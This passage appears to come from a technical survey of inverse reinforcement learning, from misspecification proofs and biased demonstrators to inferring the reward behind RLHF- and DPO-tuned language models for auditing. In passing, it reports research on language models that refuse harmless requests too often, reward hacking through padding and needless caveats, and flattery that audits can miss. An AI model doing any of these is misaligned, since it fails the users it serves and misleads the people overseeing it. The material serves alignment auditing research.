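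None of the three models can tolerate an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means they rank policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in the opposite order, and 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated. It proves that with any error in either quantity, however small, no one can guarantee a distance below 0.5. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had supposed that a small error would do little damage.

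In their example for the discount factor, an agent can go straight to its destination or stop somewhere on the way. Suppose going straight is worth 1 and the stopover is worth 0, so the agent goes straight. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 could also infer a reward of 180 for arriving at the stopover and −200 for leaving it, because 180 − 0.9 × 200 = 0. If the agent's real discount factor is 0.89, the stopover is worth 180 − 0.89 × 200 = 2 under this reward. Anyone who planned for the agent with the inferred reward and the correct discount factor would choose the stopover, which the agent doesn't want.

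Wrong transition probabilities can hide a preference in the same way. Suppose a robot trying to go right ends up going straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the robot behaves the same way under either. If the robot always went straight right when it tried to, the first reward would favour that move and the second would penalise it.

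*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the point about transition probabilities to any policy that can be derived from optimal action values.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. A driver who takes one of two roads on 50.1 percent of trips appears to prefer it by 0.004, and a slight error in the count would reverse the inferred preference. This can happen even when the rewards are large, because they can cancel, like the 180 and −200 at the stopover, and leave an agent almost indifferent. Skalse and Abate prove that fixing the overall size of the rewards doesn't remove the problem.

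These are worst cases. The learner in the stopover example could have chosen the simple reward, and it went wrong only because it chose two large rewards that almost cancelled. If the robot slipped only 1 percent of the time, the second reward would stay hidden only if it gave 199 for each diagonal. A learner that prefers small rewards would usually avoid such explanations. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, but the restriction must not exclude the true one. Shah and colleagues' result for an overconfident agent is somewhat reassuring. The agent acted on wrong transition probabilities, yet the exact planner, which assumed the correct ones, inferred a reward that earned 97.5 percent.

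### When a known bias helps

A learner that knows the demonstrator's bias can sometimes infer more from biased behaviour than from optimal behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver who wants to merge into traffic. With a planning horizon of seven steps, the driver merges between two other cars whether or not she cares much about speed. With a horizon of three or five steps, she merges if she cares little about speed but swerves off the road to overtake if she cares a lot. A learner that knows her horizon is this short can therefore infer from her choice how much she cares about speed.

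| Planning horizon | Surprise at the true reward | Similarity of the inferred reward to the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 |

The middle column is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward. There were four possible rewards, so guessing would score ln 4, or 1.386. The learner therefore found out almost nothing from the driver with the longest horizon, but observing the one with the shortest let it narrow the four possibilities to about two. The last column comes from a different inference method and measures how closely the direction of the inferred weights matches that of the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

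Random mistakes can also be informative. Someone who always takes the better of two options behaves the same whether it is better by 1 or by 2. Someone who chooses by softmax takes it 73 percent of the time in the first case and 88 percent in the second, so an observer can infer the strength of the preference from how often they choose the better option.

Chan and colleagues represented each bias as a change to one part of the Bellman equation, such as the discount factor or the probabilities of outcomes. In small random worlds with 64 possible rewards, they tested eight types of bias at various strengths. Every type except one based on loss aversion had some strength at which a learner that knew the bias inferred the reward better than it could from an optimal agent. But many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

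The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model of how the agent plans. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased agents as noisily optimal, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one grid, a short-sighted agent goes to a small reward because the larger one is beyond its horizon. A learner that assumes noisy optimality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

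The model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength gave much better results than assuming noisy optimality. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed horizon and a low discount factor, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. The demonstrators were all simulated, since nobody can assign biases to real people or check their true rewards.

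### Assuming too short a horizon on purpose

In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) found that with few demonstrations, a learner often does better using a lower discount factor than the demonstrator's, although Skalse and Abate's results seem to imply that it should use the exact one. Xu and colleagues call the learner's horizon the effective horizon.

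A long horizon lets distant rewards explain any action, so the learner can fit a small set of demonstrations in many ways, most of which fail elsewhere. A short horizon allows fewer policies. Write γ₀ for the true discount factor, γ for the learner's, N for the number of demonstrated steps, |S| for the number of states and |Π| for the number of policies that γ allows. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost by following the learner's policy is at most

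2R/(1 − γ)² × √( ln(|S||Π|/2δ) / 2N ) + R(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term is the cost of having little data, and it grows with γ. The second is the cost of planning with too short a horizon, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. The best γ is therefore usually somewhere in between.

The formula is too loose to choose γ in practice. With 100 states, 100 demonstrated steps, a true discount factor of 0.99 and 95 percent confidence, the lowest bound it gives on the loss for any γ is about 99 percent of the largest possible total. Xu and colleagues instead fit the reward to 80 percent of the data at each of 20 discount factors and keep the factor that best predicts the remaining 20 percent. They tested this on four kinds of grid world with a true discount factor of 0.99, using both a maximum entropy learner and one based on Ng and Russell's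 original method. For every amount of data they tried, the best discount factor was below the true one.

Xu and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Skalse and Abate, who ask whether the inferred reward is right. Xu and colleagues count the states in which the learner's policy differs from the expert's, in the same world and with the learner's own horizon. A reward can do well on that measure and still give bad results when someone plans with it over the true horizon.

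### Inferring attention and foresight

If the reward is already known, the learner can infer the bias instead. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who don't notice everything on the road. Each driver chooses which objects to track, weighing better plans against the effort of tracking more, and then plans as if the other objects didn't exist. A driver who tends to ignore ice may cross a harmless patch but still notice one beside a parked car, where slipping would cause a crash. If the tendency is strong enough, the driver crosses both.

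The learner looks for the biases that make the observed drives most probable, summing over the sets of objects the driver might have noticed. In tests on 1,000 simulated drivers with 125 drives each, it recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that most drivers attend to parked cars whatever their bias. The most dangerous biases may therefore be hard to detect from ordinary driving. Banerjee and colleagues also applied the method to simulated drivers in real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, but not to human drivers.

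*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) did use human data. In two simulated tasks, 52 people crossed a road on foot and 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The paper's method, SC-AIRL, assumes that people look further ahead in some situations than in others. It extends the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues by training several policies on one shared reward. In the crossing task, these policies count rewards over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and use a learned estimate for rewards after that. A separate network then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

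In situations held out from training, the method's most probable action matched the person's 64.7 percent of the time in the crossing task and 71.8 percent on the highway. The standard adversarial method, which assumes an unlimited horizon, scored 54.9 and 62.9 percent. Some of the gain may have come from the weighting network, which the researchers fitted directly to people's actions. That network could improve predictions even if its weights didn't reflect foresight. But the inferred foresight correlated with participants' questionnaire answers about anxiety and impulsivity, which is evidence from outside the task that it captures something real about them.

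A model can predict behaviour better without inferring the reward more accurately, as Shah and colleagues' experiment showed. Kim, Jeong and colleagues report that their shared reward was consistent with the one the standard method learned, so modelling foresight apparently improved the account of how people plan without much changing the inferred goal.

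## Inferring the reward behind a language model's behaviour

Unlike Pittsburgh's taxi drivers, many language models are trained to maximise a given reward function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then tunes the language model to earn high scores. An auditor who has only the tuned model can try to infer the reward from its answers. The maximum entropy model suits this problem because the solution to the usual training objective has the same exponential form.

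### The penalised optimum

The training objective also penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of tuning. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and r(x, y) for the reward. For each prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the model's own answers, and β is the price of drifting. To find the best π, define

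π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln[ π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β ln Z(x)

Substituting this for r in the objective leaves

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces this objective to control theory work from 2005 and 2007.

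With β = 0.5, if one answer has a reward 1 unit higher than another, tuning multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the reference model gave the better answer 10 percent of the time and the worse one 90 percent, the tuned model would give the better one 45 percent of the time.

If the reference model gives every answer the same probability, the penalty is an entropy bonus plus a constant, and π\* has the form of the taxi model. An informative reference also removes the problem of listing the ring road twice, because the ring road's total probability stays the same if the two entries split its original probability.

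### Learning from preferences without a planner

Computing Z(x) directly is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. RLHF avoids the sum by repeatedly generating answers, scoring them and adjusting the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) avoids this loop as well.

Their method, DPO, starts from the usual assumption about how people compare answers, the Bradley–Terry model:

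P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. When the rearranged formula replaces each reward, β ln Z(x) appears in both and cancels, because it depends only on the prompt. The difference is then

β ln[ π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β ln[ π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ]

The learner can compute the difference in reward between two answers from the probabilities that the two models give them. It adjusts π to make people's recorded preferences as probable as possible, which is ordinary supervised learning. Suppose β is 0.5, and tuning has made the first answer four times as likely as before and halved the probability of the second. The difference in reward is 0.5 × ln(4/0.5) = 1.04, which gives a predicted 74 percent chance that a person prefers the first answer.

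DPO never calls a planner because it treats the language model as the optimal policy for an implicit reward, β ln(π/π_ref). As *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out, that reward changes whenever the model does, so the formula doesn't show that training maximises any fixed reward.

The cancellation is exact, but the method also assumes that the model can represent π\*. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) constructs a case in which it can't. Three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model gives them probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, where θ is its only parameter and starts at 0. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises θ to separate them, which makes the second answer, the best one, less likely. With β = 2, θ settles near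 0.5. The best answer's probability falls from 33 to 19 percent, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.88. RLHF with the correct reward would have lowered θ.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) find in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit rewards also generalise worse than separate reward models trained on the same data, because they rely more on superficial cues in the wording.

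### Recovering a reward from a tuned model's answers

Researchers test whether an auditor could recover a hidden reward by tuning a model on a reward they know and then trying to infer that reward from the model's answers. They treat these answers as demonstrations and compare them with answers from the reference model.

Suppose someone shuffles one answer from each model to the same prompt. The odds that the first answer came from the tuned model are the ratio π/π_ref for the first answer, divided by the same ratio for the second. If π is the penalised optimum, Z(x) cancels again, and

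P(first answer is the tuned model's) = 1 / (1 + exp((r₂ − r₁)/β))

The learner can therefore fit a reward by learning to distinguish the two models' answers. It needs only samples from each model, so both can remain black boxes. It recovers differences in reward divided by β.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to infer such rewards by applying a maximum-margin method to two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, tuned to avoid toxic text. The recovered rewards correctly classified 84 and 89 percent of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic. But the training data paired toxic sentences with non-toxic ones, which partly revealed what the reward was about.

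Joselowitz and colleagues also kept the reward from each of 60 rounds of training on the smaller model. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. When the original tuning had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model did no better than guessing.

### Learning from the pairs that a reward gets wrong

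Some pairs of answers are easy to explain and give the learner little information. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) therefore give extra weight to the difficult pairs, a method they call failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning.

They tuned four small models, with 135 million to 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. The reward came from a public toxicity classifier. For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of answers to prompts likely to provoke toxic replies, with one answer from before tuning and one from after. The learner treats the later answer as the better one.

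Write Δ for the reward of the later answer minus the reward of the earlier one. The two baselines minimise different losses:

- **Maximum margin:** max(0, 0.8 − Δ). A pair stops mattering once the gap reaches 0.8.
- **Maximum entropy:** ln(1 + exp(−Δ/τ)), with the temperature τ set to 1. This is the negative logarithm of the probability in the shuffling example, with τ in place of β. A wider gap always lowers it.

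At a gap of 0.5 the losses are 0.30 and 0.47, and at a gap of 1 they are 0 and 0.31. Neither baseline requires planning, because each compares only two answers at a time.

A failure is a pair of answers that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. One version of the method finds failures using only the gap between the two rewards. It selects the worst 20 percent of pairs at first and reduces that share to zero over 100 rounds. Another version also uses toxicity labels and flags any answer whose reward has the wrong sign. In both versions, a second reward component trains only on failures, with a wider required margin or a lower temperature, and the method adds its output to the main reward.

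The table gives the results for Pythia-410M. F1 and AUC measure how well the reward separates toxic from non-toxic text, and higher is better. STARC measures the distance between the recovered scores and the true ones, ignoring scale and shift. It is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for exact opposites.

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
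| Failure-aware margin, with labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware entropy, with labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware margin, no labels | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware entropy, no labels | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Without labels, the failure-aware entropy method was the best toxicity detector. It classified 82 percent of 10,000 comments from another dataset correctly, compared with 77 percent for the maximum entropy baseline. But its scores were further from the true reward than those of either baseline. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels had the lowest STARC error, but their results show the opposite. The versions with labels got closer to the true reward, but an auditor who doesn't know what a model was rewarded for wouldn't know which labels to collect.

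The way the method treats failures may explain this. Patel and colleagues prove that stricter demands on failures leave fewer rewards that fit, but the true reward may be among those excluded. If both models give harmless answers to a prompt, the true gap between the answers' rewards may be close to zero, yet the learner treats the near-tie as an error to be corrected by widening the gap. They acknowledge that their method can treat real ambiguity as error. When few of their pairs contrasted a toxic answer with a non-toxic one, the method sometimes did worse than the baselines.

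Their proof for the maximum entropy version also contains a mistake. It assumes that lowering the temperature always raises the loss, but at a gap of 0.2, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the loss from 0.60 to 0.51.

The recovered rewards were still useful for training. When Patel and colleagues tuned a fresh 360-million-parameter model on them, its rate of toxic answers fell to about 6 percent with the failure-aware reward and 9 percent with a standard one, compared with 4 percent with the true reward.

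### Reporting uncertainty and finding shortcuts

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Their reward is a weighted sum of text features from the language model. The weights start with a normal prior centred on zero, and the learner updates them in five rounds, each using a fifth of the answer pairs. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters.

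The distribution narrowed in every round, which made the reward more useful for training. When Bou and colleagues tuned a new model on the average reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing broken fragments. Models tuned on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent, relevant text, and their toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

But a narrow distribution doesn't prove that the reward is right. More data will usually narrow it even if no weighted sum of the chosen features matches the true reward. Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty about a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from their model, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the squares of its features. An auditor can use the uncertainty to spot unfamiliar text, but not to detect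 that the model of the reward is wrong.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving better answers, for instance by padding them. Their learner picks out the tuned model's answer among several reference answers. Across five reward models, the rank correlation between the recovered and true scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Models tuned on the recovered rewards won 46 to 49 percent of comparisons with the original tuned models, where 50 percent would be a tie.

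They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into simpler features, to split each score into parts. They flagged features that contributed unusually heavily to the scores of known hacked answers. For a reward that favoured long answers, these included restatement, needless caveats and padding. In a model that refused too often, penalising the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8 to 91.2 percent. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is less useful for kinds of hacking that nobody has noticed yet.

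### What an auditor can conclude

A recovered reward can summarise how tuning changed a model's answers to the tested prompts. An auditor can check whether it favours length or flattery, and can use it to choose answers for people to inspect. The auditor can learn little from it about other subjects, so a reward inferred from toxic prompts won't show how the model gives financial advice.

It also leaves out whatever the two models have in common. If the reference model already flatters users and tuning doesn't change this, flattering answers are equally likely under both models, so the learner infers no reward for flattery. To detect the flattery, the auditor would have to compare the tuned model with a different reference model.

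A more basic objection is that the tuned model may not be close to optimal for any simple reward. Every model is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, β ln(π/π_ref), but this fit is as trivial as using the logarithm of the choice probabilities as the reward at the bus depot. Anyone with both models' probabilities can compute this reward for any answer without inverse reinforcement learning. The assumption that a much simpler reward explains the same behaviour needs testing.

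Dymetman gives two reasons why a tuned model might not match π\*. Training may stop short of the best model available, and the best available model may be far from π\*. His example uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 if the first and last tokens match. Nine sequences earn the reward, and π\* would keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. But his model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first when choosing the third. Tuned with β = 0.1, it produces 0-0-0 97 percent of the time and 0-2-0 only 1.7 percent.

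Both sequences earn a reward of 1. If the reference model had assigned them equal probability, an auditor using the formula for π\* would infer that 0-0-0 earns 0.1 × ln(97/1.7), or 0.40, more, mistaking a limit on what the model can represent for a preference.

Dymetman also notes that some recent work on reasoning models drops the drift penalty. Without it, if the reward only marks answers right or wrong, any mixture of right answers is optimal, so we can't infer anything about the reward from how often the model gives one right answer instead of another.

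### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Developers can also use inverse reinforcement learning to train a language model on examples of good answers. The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of each token in the examples. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that when future rewards are not discounted, fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of IQ-Learn, an inverse reinforcement learning method, so it already learns an implicit reward for every token.

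Learning a separate reward lets the model train on its own answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes an adversarial loop like GAIL's, in which the reward acts as the discriminator. The paper cites a result that the loss from plain imitation can grow with the square of the task's length, because an early mistake leads to situations that the examples don't cover.

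A separate reward can also improve a model's answers without further training, if the model writes several and the one with the highest reward is kept. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one learned reward to train a model, to choose among its solutions and to locate mistakes in its reasoning.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward to a small set of features of the whole answer, so that people can read what it favours. Using this reward to choose among answers improved results, as did using it for further training, even for models that had already had supervised fine-tuning. With the same approach, a single model also learned to adapt its answers to different audiences.
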